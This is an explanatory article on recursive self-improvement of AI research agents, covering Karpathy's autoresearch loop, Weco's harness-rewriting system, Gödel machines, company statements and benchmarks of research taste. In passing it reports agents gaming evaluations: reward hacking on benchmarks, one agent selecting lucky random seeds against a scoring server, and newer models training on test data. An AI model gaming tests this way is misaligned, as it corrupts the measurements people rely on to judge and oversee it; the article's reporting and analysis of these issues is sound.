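# Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents and the environments that train them

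## What recursive self-improvement means for an AI research agent

An AI research agent is a language model with tools that edits code, runs machine-learning experiments and uses the results to choose its next step. In recursive self-improvement (RSI), a system improves itself or its successor, and the improved version is better at producing the next improvement. The idea is about sixty years old and was a thought experiment for most of that time. Language models that can write and run code have turned parts of it into ordinary engineering, and several companies now say full RSI is their goal.

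Autoresearch, a program that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released in early 2026, shows the basic cycle on a very small scale. The agent reads a file of code that trains a small language model and changes something in it, such as the model's architecture or the batch size (how many examples the model sees per training step). It runs the training for exactly five minutes, then computes validation bits per byte, a measure of how well the model predicts text it did not train on; lower is better. If the number fell, the agent keeps the change; otherwise it reverts the file and tries something else. It runs about 12 experiments an hour, or roughly 100 overnight, according to *karpathy/autoresearch*, a walkthrough of the program. Fortune (2026) reported that Karpathy applied 20 of the resulting changes to a somewhat larger model, which then trained 11% faster. Tobias Lütke, who runs the software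 company Shopify, ran autoresearch overnight on internal company data and reported a 19% performance gain after 37 experiments.

An environment is an executable task with instructions, starting code, a budget and a grader, which is the program or model that turns a submission into a score. In this example, the budget is five minutes of training per experiment, and the grader is the script that computes bits per byte. An agent that makes a hundred attempts against the same validation text will keep some changes that helped only by luck on that text. Careful designs therefore let the agent test on a development set while it works, but compute the final grade on a held-out set it never sees. Karpathy's move to a larger model was a similar but informal check, since a change that exploited a quirk of the small setup would probably not have carried over.

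Autoresearch by itself is not recursive. A hundred experiments make the small model train better but leave the agent unchanged, and a hundred more nights would not make the agent a better researcher. The cycle becomes recursive only if the agent edits part of itself or its successor, and the edited version takes part in the next round.

### What has to change for the cycle to be recursive

An agent can be improved by changing its weights, which are the numbers inside the model that training adjusts, or its harness, which is the code around the model that controls its tools, memory, search and checking. Rewriting the harness is ordinary programming, so an agent that can edit a training script can edit a harness too.

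Changing the weights requires a training run, which usually uses one of two methods. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate chosen examples. For agents, these are typically trajectories, which are full records of the reasoning, actions and results of a stronger or more successful agent. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model acts, a grader scores what it did, and training makes higher-scoring behaviour more likely. RL therefore needs an environment with a working grader, while fine-tuning needs only a set of good trajectories.

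Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, left the weights alone and worked on the harness. Their system, which the company Weco AI calls AIDE², has two loops. In the inner loop an agent $a$ improves the code for some task. Each new solution $x_i$ depends on the earlier solutions and on the scores $r$ that the agent saw for them:

$$x_i = a(x_{<i},\ r(x_{<i}))$$

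The outer loop applies the same procedure one level up. An outer agent reads the earlier agents and their grades $g$, where a grade is the average held-out score that an agent earns across a set of research tasks. It then proposes a rewritten agent:

$$a_k = a^{\text{out}}(a_{<k},\ g(a_{<k}))$$

Each accepted rewrite becomes the agent that the next round edits, and this is what Srikanth and colleagues mean by recursive self-improvement.

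The notation also gives an index $k$ to the agent being revised but none to the agent doing the revising, which stayed the same. In Weco's main run, a single agent built by the company's engineers proposed all 99 rewrites, and a fixed rule kept the version with the highest grade so far. A separate experiment used one of the improved agents as the reviser. It produced further accepted improvements, but the results were too noisy to show that it revised any better than the human-built agent. Whether the main run counts as recursive depends on which of several definitions one uses.

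### Revising an answer, improving a part, improving the improver

In the loosest usage, self-improvement means that a model revises its own output. It drafts an answer, criticises the draft and writes a better one. A research agent does this when it rereads an experiment plan before running it. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) notes that such revision is easy to check but doesn't change the system, so the next task starts from the same place. Without an outside signal, such as a failed test, language models mostly cannot correct their own reasoning, and trying to do so can make their answers worse.

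A more demanding usage covers systems that make lasting changes to a component of themselves, for example a harness with better memory management or a model fine-tuned on its own successful trajectories. *The Path to Recursive Self-Improving Agents* (2026), a survey, has a useful way of writing this down. The state of a system at step $t$ has five parts: the model, the harness, the system that produces training data, the trainer, and the improvement mechanism, which is whatever procedure decides what to change and how. One round of improvement is then

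$$x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Imp}_t(x_t)$$

where $\mathrm{Imp}_t$, the improvement mechanism, is itself part of the state $x_t$. If a system changes its other parts by itself but the mechanism stays fixed, the survey places it at level 3 of a five-level scale, however large the changes are. (At level 1 people make every change, and at level 2 the system suggests changes that people check and apply.) Only when the system can also rewrite the mechanism does the survey speak of recursive self-improvement, at level 4 if it works within a bounded domain and at level 5 if it carries over to broad and shifting ones. On this scale Weco's main run looks like level 3.

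Roman Yampolskiy proposed nearly the same distinction in 2015. Weak RSI improves performance within a fixed algorithmic framework and must run into diminishing returns, while strong RSI improves the capacity to improve. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) restates this distinction and concludes that no deployed system has convincingly reached strong RSI. *MetaRSI / RSI2* finds the same gap in the research literature, where the procedure that improves the system is almost always a fixed program.

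An agent with access to its own improvement mechanism will not necessarily improve at an accelerating rate. *Recursive Self-Improvement*, an entry on LessWrong, the forum where much of the early discussion took place, contrasts an agent that makes a steady run of improvements with one that gets better at improving, and claims that each step by the second agent yields exponentially more than the last. That claim depends on a further assumption about how quickly the returns from the remaining improvements shrink. Suppose each round makes an agent 10% better at finding improvements, while the improvements still left to find yield 15% less for the same effort. Each round then delivers 1.10 × 0.85 = 0.935 of what the previous round delivered, so progress slows even though the agent is getting better at improving. If the two percentages were swapped, each round would deliver 3.5% more than the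 last. Which case holds is an empirical question. Srikanth and colleagues say they care about RSI because ordinary research and development shows diminishing returns to spending, which a research process that improves itself might offset.

### Where current research sits

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) sorts 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 along two axes, one of which is what the system improves.

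| What the system improves | An example | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Its behaviour in deployment | An agent that adds to its own tools and memory as it works | 393 |
| Its weights, through training | A model that trains on its own successful solutions | 340 |
| Its evaluator | A judge model that learns to grade more reliably | 318 |
| The research process | Agents that run experiments or discover algorithms | 139 |

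The remaining 60 papers deal with theory, limits and safety. The other axis records how far people are removed from the loop. With a human *in* the loop, a person reviews each change. With a human *on* the loop, an automatic signal such as a test suite determines which changes are kept, and people audit the outcomes and control deployment. In a closed loop, the system generates, validates and applies its own changes with no human review. Autoresearch probably belongs in the bottom row of the table, with a human on the loop, since the score determines which changes are kept overnight and a person looks at the log in the morning.

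The paper counts are rough. Chen and colleagues added 379 of the papers in a second search aimed partly at work on evaluators, so the count in that row partly reflects where they looked. One person classified the papers. The counts also leave out unpublished work from the large laboratories. Despite these problems, the survey is probably right that nearly all of the papers study what it calls bounded self-refinement, in which a system improves against a fixed external evaluator, usually with a human on the loop.

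The survey reserves "open-ended" RSI for systems that modify both themselves and the criteria for improvement, with no fixed outside standard. *The Path to Recursive Self-Improving Agents* uses a different distinction. For Chen and colleagues, an agent that had thoroughly rewritten its own improvement procedure would still count as bounded as long as it chose which rewrites to keep using tests that people wrote. Whether the improver gets better is a separate question from whether anything outside the loop still defines "better", so an agent could become much better at improving itself while people still set the standard.

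Improvement slows or stalls once an agent has learned everything that a fixed test can distinguish, as University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026) describes. Changing the tests along with the agent avoids this limit, but then someone has to show that the new tests still measure the right thing. Most builders have stayed with fixed targets. Of the 45 systems that *MetaRSI / RSI2* surveyed, 69% rely on a closed, machine-checkable target such as a test suite or a numerical objective.

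### From proof to testing

In 1965 the mathematician Irving John Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every human intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he reasoned that "an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines", that those machines could design better ones still, and that this "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The argument gives a reason to expect a first step, but it does not show that later steps would be as large or come as quickly, or explain how a machine would know that a new design is better. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, credits Eliezer Yudkowsky with popularising the term "recursive self-improvement" (RSI). Yudkowsky, whose work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute made RSI a central concern of AI alignment,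 also wrote of a "seed AI", a first system able to improve itself and so start the process.

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, supplied an exact answer to the question of how a machine could know that a change is an improvement: it should prove it. A Gödel machine starts with a program that has two parts, an ordinary problem solver and a proof searcher. The program also contains axioms that describe the hardware, the machine's own initial code, what is known about the environment, and a utility function, typically the expected sum of future rewards:

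$$u = E\left[\sum_{\tau=t}^{T} r(\tau)\right]$$

The proof searcher works through candidate rewrites together with candidate proofs, looking for a proof that making a given rewrite now gives higher utility than leaving the program as it is. When it finds one, the machine executes the rewrite, which may replace any part of the program, including the proof searcher.

If the program is left as it is, it goes on searching and might find a better rewrite later. A proof that switching now is better than leaving the program as it is therefore also proves that waiting for an alternative is not worthwhile. Schmidhuber concludes that each accepted rewrite is globally optimal relative to the axioms and the available resources. A loop like autoresearch has no comparable guarantee, because it keeps any change that beats the current score, even one that leads to a dead end.

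The guarantee requires the machine to ignore every improvement it cannot prove. Gödel's incompleteness theorem shows that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic has true statements it cannot prove, and a real machine will also miss proofs that are too long to find in the time it has. Language models meet a practical obstacle long before these limits matter, because nobody has axioms from which to derive that a new memory module, or a small change to billions of weights, will raise a score on research tasks. A system that waited for such a proof would never change anything. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, calls the study of deep learning largely an experimental science, in which even the people who run the large training runs are sometimes surprised by the results.

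Later designs therefore run the modified system and measure its performance. The Darwin Gödel Machine, published in 2025 by Sakana AI and the University of British Columbia, kept the name of Schmidhuber's Gödel machine but replaced the proof with benchmark results. This made self-modification workable but gave up the proof's guarantee. A benchmark result is noisy evidence about performance on the tested tasks, under the test's budget. Relying on benchmarks also allows reward hacking, which means raising the measured score without achieving what the score was meant to measure. A sound proof about the true utility function would prevent this, although someone would still have to write that function down correctly.

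### Who states it as a goal

The phrase "recursive self-improvement" spread well beyond specialists in mid-2026, after Anthropic published figures on how much of its code its own models write. *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article about this, reports that some observers saw the framing as marketing as well as sincere belief. The statements below come from organisations that are raising money, hiring or competing for attention, so they are better evidence of what these organisations intend than of how close they are to achieving it.

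OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sets the most specific target, "an automated AI researcher by March of 2028" that would work under human supervision on deep learning and on alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people intend. OpenAI had announced the date the previous autumn, along with an interim goal of an automated "research intern" by September 2026, which it says it has met. The Decoder described the 2028 system as fully autonomous when the date was announced, so the mention of supervision may reflect a change of aim or only of emphasis. OpenAI also writes that it does not yet know how to reach "aligned, full RSI" safely, and that rapid RSI is not necessarily an outcome to pursue. Pachocki says OpenAI focuses its research on RSI because it sees this as "the only way to remain at the frontier of AI research", though he does not endorse greatly accelerating the field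 as the right collective choice.

Sakana AI has set up an RSI Lab in Tokyo for "redesigning the AI development process itself with AI". Sakana AI's *The Next Paradigm of Artificial Intelligence* lays out four phases: models built for agents from the start, then an "AI Scientist" that does research end to end, then agents that write, benchmark and verify the code of their own underlying architectures, and finally wide access to the results. The company's distinctive bet is that this can run on modest computing budgets.

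Recursive Superintelligence (usually called Recursive), a startup, uses more ambitious wording. Its launch announcement, quoted in The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million*, describes self-improving AI as the "fastest path to superintelligence". The company plans to build AI that improves AI and then extend the method to other sciences. When Recursive signed a 410-million-dollar cloud computing agreement in July 2026, its chief executive, Richard Socher, predicted in a press release from Amazon (2026) that as the company's research loops run autonomously, their advantage "will compound". Compounding is the property that separates improving the improver from improving a part. In *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*, Recursive co-founder Clune writes of having lost sleep over whether to do this work.

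Srikanth and colleagues at Weco have the narrower stated aim of improving agents' research efficiency, meaning how good a result an agent reaches on a fixed dollar budget.

Anthropic treats RSI as a prospect it is approaching. Its *When AI builds itself* defines RSI as an AI system designing and developing its own successor fully autonomously, says "we are not there yet", and calls the outcome possible but not inevitable. It also argues that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. Anthropic expects it would slow or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same, and it thinks a pause by one company alone would accomplish much less.

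Some researchers reject the goal. In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, Weston and Foerster (2025), at Meta, propose aiming instead for AI systems that get better at doing research together with people. They consider this safer and more achievable than AI that improves without people.

### What the "self" is

These organisations propose to improve different things. Weco rewrites a harness, Sakana wants agents to rewrite the architecture of their own models, and Anthropic describes a system that builds a different system. Salvaggio objects to this looseness and asks what exactly the "self" in recursive self-improvement is. An improvement loop needs a signal to identify what is better, and each signal is an automated substitute for human judgement on a particular task. On this view, today's models cannot produce equally good signals for every layer of their own construction,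 so a good grader for code is not enough to make a system that improves itself in general. Salvaggio adds that many agents with the same training lack variety and would converge on the same ideas if left in a closed loop.

Recursive self-improvement does not seem to require a "self" that persists as one individual. Good's machine designs other machines, Anthropic's definition refers to a successor, and Sakana AI describes the Darwin Gödel Machine as an "evolving lineage of agent variants". A lineage is enough if each generation inherits the changes and those changes help it produce the next generation. Variety is harder to achieve. *The Path to Recursive Self-Improving Agents* points out that a system can maintain several lineages and favour those that lead to better results later. This helps, but variants that share one underlying model differ only in the code around it.

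The part of the objection about signals still holds, and the lineage reply makes it easier to state. For any system, we can ask what the next generation inherits and what comes from outside. In Weco's main run, each generation inherited the harness from the last. The models came from Google and Anthropic and did not change, and Weco's staff supplied the tasks, the graders, the rule for accepting a rewrite and the agent that wrote the rewrites. If an agent also retrained its own weights, another large part of the system would be inherited. The same would be true if it wrote its own graders, and the system would then lack the fixed standard that Chen and colleagues use to distinguish bounded self-refinement.

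## Setting the target: how research differs from mathematics and coding

In Weco's loop, people supplied the research tasks and the graders, and skill at mathematics and coding probably helps least with that part of the work. AI systems are now very good at both. Hall and Myers write in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (2026) that AI systems are solving complex open problems in mathematics "at a remarkable clip". SWE-bench, a standard coding test, gives a model a real codebase and a real bug report, and accepts a fix that passes the project's own tests. Anthropic reports that scores rose from the low single digits to near the maximum in two years. A model this capable could still be a mediocre researcher, because research questions usually lack the features that make proofs and programs easy to practise on.

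| | A proof | A bug fix | A machine-learning experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a correct answer? | Usually: the statement is true or false | Usually: the program should do what its users expect | Often not: some methods beat others, and nobody knows the best possible score |
| What checks it? | A proof-checking program or expert readers | The project's tests | A training run, compared with a known method |
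| How noisy and costly is the check? | No noise and little cost, once the proof is in formal language | Little noise, usually minutes | Noisy, and hours or days on expensive chips |
| Who chose the question? | Whoever posed the problem | Whoever reported the bug | Usually the researcher |
| Does a small result hold at large scale? | Yes, for every case the statement covers | Mostly, though heavy use can expose new faults | Often unknown until someone pays for the large run |

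Suppose a researcher thinks that a new loss function (the quantity that training tries to reduce) will make language models reason better. Nobody knows the best score that any loss function could reach, so the researcher can only judge the result against a reference baseline, the measured score of a known method run under the same rules. This comparison takes time. *AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a test of whether agents can improve training algorithms, reports that a researcher can usually screen an idea in minutes but needs about a day of training to settle it.

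The answer is also noisy. Lim, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI*, had the same agent train the same small model for a Python programming test three times on the same budget. The average score was 32%, with a standard deviation of 10.4 points. Some of that spread comes from the agent making different choices on each run, but it suggests that a five-point difference between two single runs would be weak evidence of a real improvement. An improvement that is clear on a small model may also disappear on a large one.

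In this comparison, "mathematics and coding" means the tasks that AI developers use to train and test models, where the question comes with a way to check the answer. The comparison is a bit unfair to mathematicians and programmers, who also choose their own questions.

### How much of AI research is coding

The most detailed breakdown of the work is in Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026). Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, modelled its list on O\*NET, a database of the tasks in about 1,000 American occupations. It sorts more than sixty tasks at frontier AI companies into six phases:

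- Decide: what to work on, what to continue and where to put resources
- Design: research ideas and engineering specifications
- Build: code and datasets
- Run: training runs, evaluations, hardware and the serving of models to users
- Analyse: experiments, models, deployments and other people's work
- Communicate: findings, feedback, status and decisions

Coding skill covers the engineering side of design and nearly all of the build phase. It also covers much of the run phase, since keeping a training job healthy mostly means reading logs and finding faults. In the analyse phase, a good programmer can write the script that plots the results but needs other knowledge to judge whether they mean what they seem to mean. Coding skill contributes very little to deciding.

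Most of what remains is research taste, or judgement about which questions matter, which results to trust and when to abandon an approach. Epoch AI broke down the tasks that need taste in more detail than the others, because people disagree about how soon AI will handle them. One such task is deciding whether to scale up a particular recipe for post-training, the training that follows a model's initial training on general text.

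Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, make a similar distinction between research engineers, who implement experiments, keep them running and fix bugs, and research scientists, who form hypotheses, interpret unexpected results and allocate computing power. According to the July 2025 expert workshop described in the report, engineering was one of the areas where AI helped most. Forecasters have also tended to focus on engineering. Participants in Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* disagreed about how fast automation would come, but all focused their answers on software engineering.

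OpenAI used Epoch AI's phases to classify the tokens (small pieces of text) that coding agents produced for its researchers between January and August 2026. In January, code for research and infrastructure dominated. Every category grew over the following months, with notable increases in technical help and the monitoring of runs, but high-level planning remained a very small share of the output.

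Fortune (2026) reported planning's small share of tokens as a minimal share of the work that researchers hand off, which is a slightly different claim. Tokens measure the volume of text. Cancelling a project takes a sentence, while implementing one takes thousands of lines, so planning would be a small share of tokens even if agents did all of it. The figure also reflects what researchers chose to delegate, which may not match what agents can do. OpenAI's data on steering seem more informative. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

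OpenAI says people still set its research priorities and judge the results, but a person can formally make a decision that an agent has largely determined. In Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), 50 professional analysts worked through a realistic statistical analysis with a coding agent. The option the agent favoured was chosen at random, and the analysts went with it 86% of the time. They were not AI researchers, so the rate may differ inside an AI laboratory. The result is still a reason to doubt that people are exercising their own judgement just because they sign off on the choices.

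### Three experiments at Anthropic

Anthropic has published three experiments on how far its models have moved from coding towards research. The one closest to coding has a fixed goal. Anthropic asks each model it releases to make the code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. The model rewrites the code, times it and repeats. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3x in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52x in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4x. Data Science Dojo reports a speed-up of 69.61x for the later Mythos 5, on what looks like the same test.

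Anthropic warns that the multiple depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and cautions against reading it as a real-world training speed-up. The comparison between models is more informative than the multiple of 52. The task resembles research in that it needs many rounds of trial and measurement. On the five points above, though, it is closer to a bug fix, because Anthropic chose the question, and a timer and a set of tests determine the answer.

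The next experiment tested how well Claude chooses the next step in research, a judgement that has no test suite. From real sessions between January and March 2026 in which its researchers used Claude on open-ended problems, such as working out why a training run kept crashing, Anthropic selected 129 moments where the researcher had taken a wrong direction before correcting it. Various Claude models saw only the work up to that point and proposed a next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. It favoured the best model of November 2025 in 51% of cases and the best model of April 2026 in 64%.

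These were moments when the person was known to have chosen badly, so 50% does not mean parity. Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments where the person's next move was already strong, and there the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. A rough calculation puts the two results together. If researchers go astray in a fraction $p$ of all such moments, a model's overall share of wins is

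$$0.64\,p + 0.20\,(1-p)$$

which passes 50% only when $p$ is above about 0.68. So a model would be the better chooser overall only if researchers were going wrong about two-thirds of the time. (This treats both sets as typical of their kind, which they may not be, and it ignores how much better or worse each suggestion was.) The rise from 51% to 64% is real evidence of improvement on hard moments. It doesn't show that a laboratory should let the model choose.

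In the third experiment, agents ran a whole project. The problem was weak-to-strong supervision: how to train a strong model using only the labels of a weaker one, as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The measure is performance gap recovered (PGR):

$$\mathrm{PGR} = \frac{\text{student's score} - \text{weak teacher's score}}{\text{score with correct labels} - \text{weak teacher's score}}$$

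A PGR of 0 means the strong student did no better than its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means it did as well as if it had trained on correct answers. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used two small open Qwen models so that each training run took less than two hours. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents, which shared findings and code with each other, reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

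The comparison between the agents and the human researchers is uneven. The agents put in 800 hours in total, while two people working eight-hour days for a week would put in 112. The agents could also submit to the scoring server as often as they liked. In an extreme case, one agent tried many random seeds (the starting values that make training runs differ), kept the model that happened to score best and built on it. Wen and colleagues concede that the test set had in effect become a development set, so they tried the two most representative ideas on new kinds of data. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method recovered 0.94 of the gap on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, which was still twice the human baseline. The runner-up recovered 0.75 on mathematics but worsened performance on coding.

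The result did not transfer cleanly to a production-scale model. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the top ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production infrastructure, the gain was half a point, which is within the noise. They suspect this is because they tested only one simple way of reading the model's preferences. They also say that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the models and data on which the agents found them. Some whole directions may give different results at larger scale. For instance, reinforcement learning mostly failed on the small models but might work on more capable ones.

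People had also chosen the problem, and Anthropic says they deliberately picked one unusually well suited to automation, with a single objective measure of success. Within those limits, the agents went well beyond programming by forming hypotheses and designing the experiments to test them. Wen and colleagues found in development runs that agents did worse under a prescribed workflow, because agents left alone would use a little compute to test an idea's main assumption before starting full training.

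### Agents tune more than they rethink

A researcher whose method has stopped improving can adjust its settings or try a different method. Lim and colleagues measured how often agents do each. They analysed 1,338 trajectories from PostTrainBench, a benchmark in which an agent has ten hours on one GPU to post-train a small model for a given test. A strategy, in their terms, is a combination of training algorithm, data source and training stages. Everything else, such as the learning rate or the data format, counts as execution. For an agent that starts with strategy $s_1$ and never leaves it, the shortfall splits in two:

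$$V^* - V(\tau) = \big[V^* - V^*(s_1)\big] + \big[V^*(s_1) - V(\tau)\big]$$

Here $V^*$ is the best score any strategy could reach, $V^*(s_1)$ is the best score the initial strategy could reach with perfect execution, and $V(\tau)$ is the score the agent got. If these are 90, 70 and 65, the agent is 25 points short, and more tuning can recover at most 5 of them.

The agents were good at execution. Average benchmark performance rose from 10.4% to 23.0%, according to a Turing Post article about the paper. But the agents changed strategy in only 74 of the 3,557 pairs of consecutive training runs (2.1%). The starting strategy also depended more on the agent than on the task. Agents running in Claude Code usually began with supervised fine-tuning of all the model's weights, while those in Codex CLI usually trained only a small set of parameters. The agents rarely switched even when their initial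 strategy was working poorly, as on AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems where their scores stayed close to zero.

To find out what was missing, Lim and colleagues then gave an agent a journal of past experiments, a library of training know-how and a second agent that reviewed its results. With these additions, the agent closed 75% of the gap to the official instruction-tuned model, up from 49%. It adopted all 22 of the reviewer's suggestions about execution but none of its 21 suggestions about strategy. On AIME 2025, about 14 million extra tokens yielded one more solved problem. When a person reviewed the plan before training, the agent accepted a different strategy and then kept to it.

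Instructing the agent mid-run worked better. Lim and colleagues copied a run partway through, told the copied agent to switch to a named alternative, and compared its result with the original run's final result. The copy scored higher on all three benchmarks, by up to 17.44 points. When they told the agent only to reconsider, without naming an alternative, it reaffirmed its existing plan every time. This is fairly good evidence that the agent could carry out the better strategy but would not choose it. However, there was only one run per benchmark, and the researchers chose both when to intervene and which alternative to name. These interventions also used Opus 4.6. Preliminary runs with newer models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5 gave unstable results or trained on test data, so the finding may not hold for them.

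AI4AI-Bench covers newer models and tests work closer to the core of machine learning. Chi and colleagues took ten research codebases, each with a different kind of training algorithm. An agent has four hours on one GPU to improve the algorithm, and it can freely consult a proxy measure that takes little compute. The modified code then trains a model from scratch for up to twelve hours, and an evaluator hidden from the agent scores the result. Scores are on a common scale, where 0 is a model that has learned nothing, 0.1 is the codebase's original algorithm, and 1.0 is the highest value the metric can take.

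Across 290 attempts the mean score was 0.166, and 124 attempts ended below 0.1, meaning the agent had made things worse or produced no usable model. The best system, Claude Opus 5, averaged 0.250. These scores are less bad than they look, because the top of the scale is a perfect result, such as full marks on a programming test or zero prediction error, which may be out of reach for any algorithm on such small models. There was also no human baseline, so we can't tell from the scores whether agents do worse than people.

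Of the agents' 263 submissions with a classifiable change, 122 changed how the model learns, by altering the loss, the learning signal, the update rule or the data. The other 141 made changes such as adjusting the length of training or the hyperparameters, which are settings, such as the learning rate, that the algorithm takes as given. The first group averaged 0.226 and the second 0.126. Stronger systems changed how the model learns more often, so some of the difference is due to the systems themselves. Without the task with the largest wins, the averages were 0.182 and 0.128.

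Raising the models' reasoning effort from the lowest setting to the highest increased the share of submissions that changed the learning procedure from 8% to 64%, and the mean score from 0.094 to 0.196. This is compatible with Lim and colleagues' finding that extra computation only refined an existing plan, since an agent that reasons more may start with a bolder plan and still never abandon it.

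Some of the successful submissions were inventive. One task started with an algorithm that averages the weights of 72 models. An agent built a test rig that scored a new mixture in 0.38 seconds, down from about 190, and used it to compare five methods. In another task, agents replaced reinforcement learning on a board puzzle with imitation of optimal moves, and some got perfect scores. Chi and colleagues correctly count this as a change to how the model learns, but the method needs a source of optimal moves. Most training problems have no such source, so a successor model might gain little from the discovery.

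Chi and colleagues also cite a comparison in which autoresearch, Karpathy's overnight loop, performed worse than two standard optimisation programs. Its edits behaved like a search over hyperparameters.

### The argument over research taste

These differences may matter less than they seem to. Anthropic argues that ideas on the scale of the Transformer, the architecture behind current language models, come years apart. In between, people mostly scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and models are now very good at this. By Anthropic's account, setting direction is only a single-digit percentage of the work. If people kept 5% of the labour and AI did the rest almost instantly, the labour could get done up to 20 times faster ($1/0.05$) without any improvement in the models' taste, though experiments would still have to wait for chips.

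Chi and colleagues would probably reply that the 95% is the wrong kind of progress, because hardware eventually limits how fast code can run and the supply of human text is finite, whereas a better training algorithm gets more out of every later run. They conclude that most of the compounding in recursive self-improvement has to come from algorithms. This seems too strong, because later runs inherit faster code as well, and gains from algorithms may also run out. But there is a real disagreement about whether a long series of engineering fixes adds up to the same thing as a few good ideas. Toner and colleagues found that experts with strong views on automation fell into two camps, one expecting rapid progress towards very advanced systems and the other an early plateau. Because the camps make different assumptions about how AI research works, new data may not resolve their disagreement.

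Anthropic suggests another possibility, that agents running many cheap experiments might find by brute force what a researcher with excellent taste would have guessed. Wen and colleagues ask whether research needs taste at all or just diversity. Their results are mixed. When all nine agents started without assigned directions, they soon converged on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still nearly tripled the human baseline. When the agents reached 0.97, their diversity came partly from people, who had given each one a different, deliberately vague starting direction. Brute force also depends on cheap trials, and trials at the scale of a frontier model are very expensive.

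Or taste may improve, as other skills have. Anthropic points out that models once failed to explain why a joke is funny and then became good at it. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) provides the strongest evidence for this view. It separates taste from coding by having the model under test design the experiments while a fixed second agent writes all the code. Each of its eight tasks sets the research problem in advance. It measures how much computing power the model needs for experiments to match the best human expert's score on that task. Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much as the expert, an advantage of 2.3x (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), and a run cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert's.

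Sherburn estimates that this advantage has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. Final scores on the same tasks show no such acceleration. Both trends can hold because, when extra computing power raises scores only slowly, a small gain in score can be equivalent to a large increase in computing power. The three-month figure is therefore an unreliable basis for a forecast. Even so, TasteVal makes it hard to argue that models cannot design good experiments.

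TasteVal does not test how well models choose problems, and their results on that are weaker. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had experienced AI safety researchers compare research proposals and kept 92 pairs on which the researchers had strong views. Claude Fable 5 picked the preferred proposal 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for another human researcher. In political economy, Hall and Myers found that the newest models design better studies than those in a leading political scientist's published work, but mostly fail to pick better questions. Schwartz (2026), in *Claude-shaped science*, reports a similar pattern in physics. Claude noticed that one kind of exact calculation appears in ecology, population genetics and a dozen other fields. The connections were often correct but scientifically unremarkable until experts in those fields steered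 the work towards questions they cared about.

Even if choosing problems is a skill like any other, an agent needs a training signal to learn it. Developers can train agents in experimental design by scoring how much computing power it takes to reach a given result. For choosing problems, the closest thing to a score so far is agreement with experts, who often disagree with each other. Whether the question turned out to matter would be a more reliable signal, but that can take years to find out.

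## Specifying a research task an agent can practise on

Since nobody has a good training signal for choosing problems, people who build research environments usually choose the problem themselves and leave the agent to solve it. They still have to decide what the agent starts from, what it may change, how long it has, what feedback it sees and what its score means. These decisions largely determine which research skills the agent practises.

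Karpathy's autoresearch is close to the simplest design that works. The agent may rewrite only the file that trains a small model. A second file, which it may not change, prepares the data and computes the score, and a third holds instructions that a person writes and revises. Each run has a five-minute limit, which makes experiments on one machine comparable. The score is in bits per byte, which stays comparable if the agent changes the model's vocabulary, whereas a loss per token would shift just because the tokens had changed size.

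Cai, Saeidi and Behl (2026), in *ML-AutoResearch*, give a formal version that covers this design and most larger ones. A task has four parts:

$$T = (q,\ d,\ \mathcal{C},\ \mathcal{V})$$

Here $q$ is the instructions, $d$ describes the data, $\mathcal{C}$ is the starting code, and $\mathcal{V}$ is the evaluation function, or grader. The agent has at most $H$ rounds. In each round it sees file contents, command outputs and any scores so far, then takes one action $a_t$, such as editing a file, running a command or submitting a solution. It may submit several times, and the best submission is the result:

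$$s^* = \max_{a_t \,\in\, \text{submissions}} \mathcal{V}(a_t)$$

(For autoresearch the maximum becomes a minimum, since lower is better.)

Counting the best submission makes sense for Cai and colleagues, who want good trajectories to train on, but it tends to overstate an agent's performance. If an agent submits ten equally good solutions and the scores are noisy, the highest score will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations too high. Counting only the last submission avoids this and also tests whether the agent can tell which of its versions is best. Agents sometimes can't. Wang, Yi and colleagues (2026) found in *RSI-Forge* that some final submissions scored below a version the same agent had saved earlier.

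### The question and the starting solution

A task builder can take the research question from an open contest, a published paper or an expert. A contest provides a strong record to beat. A paper provides a method and a measured result, so the builder knows that improvement is possible. Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026), in *ResearchGym*, took five papers from 2025 conferences and kept each paper's data, evaluation scripts and older methods, but removed the new method. The agent has to beat the older methods with a method of its own. *RSI-Atlas* (2026) arranges papers into chains by citation, has the agent work on a limitation that a later paper states, and hides that paper from the agent.

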